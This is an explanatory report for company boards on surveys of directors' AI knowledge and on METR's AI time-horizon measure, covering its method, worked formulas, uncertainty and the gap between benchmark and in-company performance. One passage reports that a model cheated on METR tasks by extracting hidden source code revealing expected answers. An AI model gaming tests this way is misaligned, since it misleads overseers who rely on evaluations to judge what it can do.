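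Many companies don't know whether their directors use AI for meetings. In the spring survey by Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, 71% of public-company respondents were unsure. The main risk is a breach of confidentiality, because board papers can contain takeover plans and legal advice. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 54% of directors said they had no guidance on what was allowed.

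That is a real problem, but a different one. A director of the wholesaler could summarise every set of board papers with a chatbot and never ask what control replaced the clerk, while a director who had never used one might ask straight away. Personal use probably helps a little, since someone who has seen a chatbot make up a number has reason to doubt a report that sounds certain. But it teaches directors very little about an agent that can write to suppliers and move money, so high rates of use are not evidence of good oversight.

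### What the surveys can and cannot measure

All these surveys collected opinions or recollections, and none tested what directors know. A simple, non-technical test could describe an agent with a time horizon of five hours and ask whether the company can therefore leave it running for five hours. Directors who wrongly said yes would not know they were mistaken, so their self-ratings would not reveal the error.

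Directors who find AI interesting are also more likely to answer a survey about it, so the surveys may well overstate how engaged boards are. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell something to the boards they describe.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What the sponsors sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | January–February 2025 | 695 directors and executives | Audit and consulting |
| NACD | 2025 | More than 200 US public-company directors | Membership and training for directors |
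| Protiviti and BoardProspects | Last quarter of 2025 | 772 directors and executives | Consulting and director recruitment |
| BCG | March 2026 | 351 CEOs and 274 directors | Consulting |
| Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance | March–April 2026 | Staff of 106 companies, mainly secretaries and lawyers | Audit and consulting, and membership for governance staff |
| Corporate Board Member and Diligent | 2026 | 104 US public-company directors | Events and governance software |
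| OnBoard | Closed June 2026 | 531 directors, executives and governance staff | Board software |

Consulting firms benefit when boards feel behind. This affects which questions they ask and which results they headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. Figures about concrete steps, such as whether a board has an education plan, are the least flattering to boards and also more reliable, because respondents can check the answer.

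### Counting the experts

Several groups have used companies' public filings, rather than opinion surveys, to count directors with AI expertise, and their results vary widely. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* finds that the share of directors at 500 large US companies with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with any technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. An unnamed report cited by Axios found that 13% of these companies had at least one director with AI-related expertise. According to Corporate Compliance Insights (2025), the accounting firm EY found that nearly half of the 100 largest US companies cited AI when describing their directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier.

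The figures differ partly because one counts people and the other counts companies. The rest of the gap comes mostly from different definitions of expertise. EY's examples range from running a company that was investing in AI to completing a certificate in AI ethics. Boards also replace only a few members each year, so a jump from 26% to nearly half is more likely to reflect new wording and short courses than an influx of experts. The Conference Board's 2.7% may be too low, since a director can understand AI well without the company mentioning it. These counts are not much use as a benchmark for a board that wants to know whether it has enough expertise.

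### Do boards that know more get better results?

The most quoted evidence that companies with AI-savvy boards perform better comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which companies fund through memberships. In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US-listed companies for 162 words related to AI and other new technologies. They called a board "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified, and 26% of boards met that standard. Companies with these boards had a return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money in the business) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below theirs.

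These two numbers are a single finding, because if 26% of companies average 10.9 points above the overall mean, the other 74% must average about 3.8 points below it. The gap is still large, but it has several possible explanations besides the directors' knowledge.

The companies with savvy boards were much bigger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry average. Large, profitable companies can attract the directors they want, so success may bring in the experts. The biographies and the financial results cover the same period, early 2021 to early 2024, so the study can't show which came first. A biography also shows what a director has done, or how the company chose to describe it, and either is only loosely related to what the director understands.

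The history of the research gives another reason for caution. In 2019, using an older list of keywords, the same centre found that companies with digitally savvy boards performed about 30% better on several measures. When the researchers repeated the analysis in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. When they updated the keywords, the link returned. Weill and colleagues conclude that the older skills had become standard and no longer set a company apart. But the companies whose boards still lacked those skills, 28% of the total, did not do measurably worse, as they should have if the skills had been producing the profits. Another explanation is that fashionable terms appear first in the biographies of directors at companies that are already doing well. The title of a later article by Weill, Woerner and Banner, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*,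 therefore claims more than the data can support.

In Protiviti's survey, 63% of respondents who reported high returns from AI said their boards discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those who reported low returns. Protiviti's percentages imply that about 43% of the boards that discuss AI at every meeting are at companies reporting high returns, compared with about 9% of the other boards.

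The difference is large, but the same person supplied both answers, and the "return" is that person's impression, not a figure from the accounts. More than half of the low-return group said it was still too early to see any return. A company that has barely started with AI has no returns to report and little to discuss, so both answers would be low even if board discussions had no effect. Industry matters too. At technology, media and telecommunications companies, 55% of boards discuss AI at every meeting, and many of those companies would probably profit from AI whatever their boards do.

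Among respondents whose boards had no written policy on AI in board work, 55% rated their board's effectiveness favourably, compared with 81% where there were basic guidelines, 79% where there was a formal policy and 88% where the policy was enforced. OnBoard similarly argues that the policy itself must be helping because the ratings rise at every step, but they fall slightly between basic guidelines and a formal policy. Even a steady rise would prove little, since well-run boards are more likely to write policies in the first place.

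A more convincing study would follow companies that gained or lost an AI expert for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a director's sudden illness. It would also need a better measure of success than profit. If the wholesaler's directors had insisted on a second check for new bank details, they might have prevented a $3 million fraud, but return on equity would not have shown the avoided loss.

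Training would be easier to study. A directors' association could randomly assign half the people who sign up for a course to take it now and the rest to take it six months later. In the meantime, it could give both groups the same proposal to let an AI agent pay invoices, and researchers could compare how many people in each group asked what would happen when the agent made a mistake.

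## What does an AI time horizon measure?

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can manage, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and an agent's horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds 50% of the time. By November 2026, the best agents had a horizon of about a working week, mostly on technical tasks whose results a computer can check. A company would want a success rate closer to 99% from an agent that pays suppliers. The task length at that rate is far shorter, and nobody has measured it properly.

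### How METR gets the number

The method starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions. Every task is self-contained, and a computer scores the result.

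METR then hires skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them as they do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only. This gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does (one hour and four hours average out at two hours, not two and a half). Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. In the two sets that contained the longer tasks, just 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

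These testers know their field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take someone who knows the system well less than half an hour.

Next, the agent attempts the tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and keeps it working step by step. The agent now makes six separate attempts at each task, compared with about eight in the original paper. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieved.

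METR also has to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A run like this doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

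Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

### A worked example from August 2025

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use to predict yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success at length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

- P is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the length of the task in skilled-human working time.
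- h₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings. The difference between the two logarithms is how many times t must double to reach h₅₀.
- exp is the exponential function, meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

If a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Shorter tasks give a higher P. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. METR's software finds the values of h₅₀ and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

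For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, at 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that links to METR's report on the model.

Those two points determine β. 137 minutes is about 5.5 times as long as 25 minutes, or 2.45 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a β of about 0.565. This means that each time a task doubles in length, GPT-5's odds of success fall by a little over 40%. The odds are even at 2 hours 17 minutes, so at twice that length the chance of success is about 36%.

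The same curve gives a rough estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. Dividing by 0.565 gives about 8.1 doublings below the horizon, and halving 137 minutes that many times leaves about 30 seconds. On this curve, a model with a horizon of more than two hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

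An agent can also fail often at tasks well within its horizon. For a ten-minute task, GPT-5's success rate on the curve is 89%. If the wholesaler's 400 daily invoices were like METR's tasks, the agent would fail on about 42 of them each day. Invoices are not software tasks, so the real number could be much higher or lower. A failure does not necessarily mean a wrong payment. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's older o1 model and found that it had given up too early in half of them.

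### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler way to convert between success rates. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take to do it. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

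The idea is plausible because a long task is often a chain of steps, and failing at one step can ruin the whole task. It implies that the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it.

For GPT-5, the two approaches give quite different lengths:

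| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 min |

METR published the logistic figures for 50% and 80%. The others in that column extend its curve to higher success rates.

When Ord proposed the model, the evidence fit it fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the measurements were. But most measured ratios are below the predicted one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times. For GPT-5, the factor was 5.5.

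Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant. Agents tend to fail early, and those that get past the start are less likely to fail in each later minute. Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates their success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. One possible reason for the decline, which the original paper had already raised, is that some tasks are easier than others of the same length. An agent still working after an hour is more likely to be on one of the easier tasks.

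The people in METR's tests did not fail at a constant rate either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success at 12 hours would have been 0.4%, since 12 hours is eight half-lives (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours). People may be better than agents at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which could explain the slower decline. But the group also mixed stronger and weaker testers, which would slow the decline even if each person failed at a constant rate.

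For a board, the short end matters more, because few companies would give an agent work that it fails half the time. Where METR has published an 80% horizon, directors should use it rather than a conversion from the 50% figure. Ord's formula still gives a rough upper limit when only the 50% horizon is available.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates and says its tasks cannot support an estimate at 99%. That estimate would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to complete them. In its original paper, METR could not give a confident estimate even at 95%.

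Faulty tasks are a particular problem at high success rates. If one task in a hundred has a scoring mistake that makes it impossible to pass, the 50% horizon barely changes, but an agent would have to pass every other task to reach 99%.

The 30-second figure for GPT-5 is also of limited use, because METR's tasks of that length are mostly single steps, such as choosing the right file from a list. An agent that gets 99% of these right has not shown that it can carry out even a short series of actions. And both formulas assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an agent fails at random in 2% of its runs whatever the task length, its success rate never reaches 99%, so it has no 99% horizon.

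The middle of the curve is also in some doubt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for them as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could change the figure greatly.

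A board can still reasonably ask for 99% reliability, but the company will have to get the evidence by running the agent hundreds of times on its own tasks and counting the failures.

### From two seconds to five hours

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over those six years (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). After reading failed runs, they thought newer models were better at using tools, reasoning and adapting when something went wrong. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of the 31 failures they examined, while o1 did so in 2 of 32.

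In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times measured from people. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models themselves had not become better or worse, and most of the change in the estimates came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

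The table gives the revised estimates for some well-known models, along with the figure for Opus 4.6 that Cotra, who works at METR, gave in March 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
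| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, so its current figures for the older models may differ a little from these.

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. Its software draws thousands of new random samples from the tasks and runs it already has, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. For Opus 4.5, the true figure could plausibly be about half the estimate or more than twice it.

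METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon, because a task suite that happens to be too easy raises every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves were less stable.

### The tests run out of hard tasks

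By early 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. This is a problem because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent passes nearly everything, a handful of the longest tasks determines where its curve crosses 50%, and one more pass or failure can move the horizon by hours. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, and why Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

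On November 20, 2026, METR released results from a new suite of tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know how far public models could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

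Faisal gives no confidence interval for the working week. It is safest to assume the uncertainty is large, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Skilled people who will spend a week on a test are hard to find, and some of them would fail.

METR also added tasks that need judgement and that a computer can't mark. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff decided whether the tests were good enough to use. None were, but the newest models had improved. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

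### How fast is the horizon growing?

The answer depends on the starting date. The yearly figures below follow from the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days | 3.4 times | Kwa and colleagues |
| From 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times | METR |
| From 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | METR |
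| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Faisal |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling time suggests, but it is harder to tell how much faster because shorter periods contain fewer models. News reports also mix up the periods. Newsroom America, for example, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart, but the paper's main result was seven months, and growth was faster only among its most recent models.

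Forecasts based on the slower trend now look too low. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended that trend and expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but said the faster recent trend could bring it as early as late 2026. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month in mid-2027. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered the forecasts for software much too conservative.

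A doubling time can also be used to estimate roughly how long a company must wait for agents to become more reliable. In the original data, the 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace as the 50% horizon, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. If today's agents have a curve as steep as GPT-5's, those with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours. From that point, the 80% horizon would take about nine months to reach 40 hours, and the 99% horizon would take nearly two and a half years. Ord's constant rate would shorten these waits to about six months and 22 months. The 99% figures are little more than guesses, since nobody has measured that horizon for any model.

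The model a company uses may also have no published horizon. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test them all. When it issued its warning in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### What a horizon does not tell a company

METR lists several ways people misread its results. Confusing a time horizon with an agent's running time matters more now, because a horizon of a working week does not mean a company can safely leave an agent alone for a week.

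A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an AI can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do the work of someone with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and doing things that a computer can't score, and an experienced employee knows far more about the company than METR's testers knew about their tasks. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and software, all doubling every two to six months. But METR expects that across everything people are paid to do, the longest horizons will be hundreds or thousands of times the shortest, so an accounts department should not assume that the horizon for its work is near the top of that range.

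Finally, the success rate across many tasks does not give the chance of success on a particular one. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours, but METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the test tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the wholesaler's agent only sometimes fails to resolve a disputed bill, a second attempt may well succeed, but if it always gets that kind of dispute wrong, trying again only produces another wrong answer and perhaps another letter to the supplier. The time horizon doesn't distinguish between these two cases. A company can tell them apart by running the agent several times on old disputes whose correct outcomes it knows.

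## How well do measured time horizons predict work inside a company?

Published time horizons are a poor guide to the length of task a company can safely delegate. The figure for a single model could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and horizons for other kinds of work can be many times shorter. On real work at OpenAI and Google, agents seem to reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes, although benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) suggest they should manage tasks of several hours. Horizons are more useful for tracking how fast AI is improving, though researchers disagree about whether agents improve as quickly at real work.

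### The margin of error for one model

In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the time-horizon measure, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, said he had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate was then 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's larger task set, introduced later that month, narrowed the interval to roughly 3 to 12 hours, which is still very wide for a board that wants to write a number into a policy. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, Kwa saw little point in asking whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

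The method matters too. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Choice of method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
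| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, giving the model a better record shortens its 50% horizon. This happens because METR's curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the software fits a flatter curve, which reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. So if a new version of the wholesaler's agent stopped making silly mistakes on short tasks, it would be more useful to the company, but its published 50% horizon could fall.

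METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Most of the drop in the third row comes from five research-engineering tasks. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how far a few tasks can move a result.

The human times are also rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. But ErnestScribbler found that horizons rose by 28% to 47% after accounting for people who tried a task and failed, since METR's averages include only those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

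The 80% horizon is closer to what a company needs, but it is no more certain than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, Barry found that reasonable choices of curve changed the 80% horizon by a factor of about two and the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR takes both horizons from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. As Kwa points out, better results on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

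A board that wants a higher success rate may also gain little by shortening its time limit. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes. That falls within the range of 2 to 30 minutes where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they take people longer. If the wholesaler's work followed the same pattern, cutting the limit from 25 minutes to five would barely reduce mistakes.

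Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty rises with task length in the same way beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. The working-week horizons that METR reported in November 2026 are longer than that.

### Different work, different horizons

METR's tasks mostly involve software. When it applied the same method to visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. Kwa also estimated that an older model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

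Those measurements are from 2025, and the ratio may well have changed. But the difference matters to a company because an agent may do the same job through a data connection or on a screen. The wholesaler's agent might read purchase orders through a direct data connection, which is close to what METR tests. If the warehouse system is too old for that, the agent has to open it on a screen and find the right box. Dividing a five-hour horizon by 40 to 100 means the same model would have a horizon of only 3 to 7.5 minutes when it checks the same invoice on a screen.

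For some work, task length may not predict AI success at all. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and Kwa did not know why it failed to predict the results. Nguyen and Fithian cite a broader study by Mertens and colleagues, published in April 2026, that used thousands of workers' evaluations of tasks from across the economy. It found that the time a task takes a human only weakly predicted whether AI succeeded.

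Any limit based on task length has a serious problem if long tasks fail no more often than short ones. A cap on the length of invoice disputes, for example, would then reduce how much work the company loses with each failure, but it would not make failures rarer.

### Missing context and messy goals

Unlike much company work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of a particular organisation. Suppose a supplier bills the wholesaler $200 less than the purchase order because a manager agreed a discount by phone in March. An employee who was in the office that day can settle the mismatch in a minute. The agent has no record of the call, so being good at matching documents won't help it.

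People also change their minds, give vague instructions and take days to answer. Kwa notes that METR's suite had no tasks in which the agent exchanged messages with a person, and that most human projects lasting months depend on working with others. Kwa therefore finds it unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. It could describe an agent that works for years with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback.

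The scoring adds another bias. METR needs tasks that a computer can mark, and AI developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results. Models therefore get the most practice at work that is easiest to test. Kwa thinks it is hard to build automatically marked tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It also warns that improvement may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

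METR's November 2026 update tried to avoid this problem by having people mark the work. Models failed to design usable tests of AI systems and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results. METR has no time horizon for this kind of judgement, so a company that wants an agent to decide which suppliers to trust has no published figure to start from.

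### Ten minutes at OpenAI and Google

Two AI developers have released figures from their own work. OpenAI's are in a November 2026 post on research acceleration and AI's "jagged frontier", the uneven mix of things AI does well and badly. Google's are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary of how the model performed in tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with benchmark horizons at an 80% success rate. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's calculations imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

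METR had not measured benchmark time horizons for all the models, so Naam took their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and used estimates to convert them into METR-style horizons. An error in the conversion would change the ratios. Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, but these compare each company's results with an estimate for the best model available anywhere on September 1, 2026. The smaller ratios are fairer because they match the models on both sides of the comparison.

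Other evidence suggests that the gap is real, though its size is uncertain. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, the working-week horizon that METR reported in November corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours, or 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If the curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon is about four hours, or about 20 times OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's October 2026 success rates, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, offer a rough check on the internal figure. If the typical tasks in those two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through these points gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although it lies far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon would be about one-eighteenth of METR's working week.

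### Why the gap may exaggerate the difference in ability

Part of the gap could arise because METR times skilled outsiders, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as people who already know the code. If OpenAI and Google based task lengths on their own staff, adjusting for this difference alone would cut a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. A company should expect the same effect, since its managers judge a task's length by how long their own employees take.

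Impossible tasks could also have a large effect, and Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its tests, but people at work regularly ask for things that nobody could do, because a file is missing or the request contradicts itself. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that cuts the 80% horizon to about 43% of its original length, even though the agent's ability on the possible tasks hasn't changed. If 18% are impossible, the agent must succeed on nearly 98% of the rest, and the horizon falls to about one-seventeenth of its original length.

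These explanations partly excuse the models, but they are much less useful to a company. If the wholesaler's agent receives an invoice for an order that does not exist, it should stop and ask someone. If it pays the invoice, the company loses money, even if METR would have considered the task unfair.

METR and OpenAI may also define success differently. METR's software compares a result with a fixed pass mark, while OpenAI's figure depends on whether a person stepped in. People sometimes step in because their plans have changed, which would make the agent look worse than it was. The agent would look better than it was if they left a mediocre result alone because they were busy, which may also happen.

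### Six models and an employee's standard

Epoch AI tested six models as agents on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI publishes that index, so it had no obvious reason to want its top scorers to fail.

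The test does not produce a time horizon, and one research group's work may differ a lot from an accounts department's. Work below an employee's standard can still be valuable, but only if someone competent checks and corrects it. A nearly correct draft may save an analyst half a day. At the wholesaler, a nearly correct payment draft helps the clerk, who can fix the mistake before it reaches the bank, but an agent that pays on its own would send the payment with the mistake in it.

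### A delay or a lasting gap?

Defenders of time horizons mostly accept these limits but argue that the trend matters more. Kwa wrote that the original paper's main purpose was to estimate how fast horizons grow, and that any model's exact horizon was less important. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so even large errors in individual task lengths have little effect on the estimated doubling time. Kwa and colleagues also found similar, though noisier, trends in subsets of their tasks.

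On this view, the gap between benchmarks and real work is a delay. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will do at work in about 18 months what they do on benchmarks now. The gap could also narrow if developers find better ways to train models on work that people have to grade, or if companies give agents more of the context their employees have.

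OpenAI's data partly support this. Fitting the same kind of curve to its March 2026 success rates (23% and 13%) gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. The horizon rose to 2 hours 15 minutes by October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than doubling every 3.6 months, but still very fast.

The 80% horizon is less encouraging, rising only from about 13 minutes to 16 on these rough curves. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict, and concludes that the gap is widening. Four months is a short period, and staff may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them. But if the pattern is real, agents are getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and the wholesaler would benefit far more from dependability.

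A critic in Transformer, a publication about AI, disputes that agreement between benchmarks makes the trend robust. Many of the other benchmarks also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long people take to do them, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence for the trend. This is a good argument against applying the trend to all work, but a weaker one against the finding that models have improved quickly at software. OpenAI's own usage also suggests that they have.

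Even perfect measurements of past time horizons would not settle how they will change in the future. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. The models fit the past about equally well but produced very different forecasts. A board should therefore be wary of a plan that relies on agents reaching a particular horizon by a particular quarter.

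### Data that could settle it

The most useful evidence would come from a fixed sample of real company tasks. The company would record how long each task takes one of its own employees, mark the impossible ones, and give the same sample to every new model. Reviewers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge the results. Over a year or two, this would show whether the real-work horizon grows as fast as the benchmark horizon. OpenAI's current figures can't show this because the mix of tasks changed from month to month.

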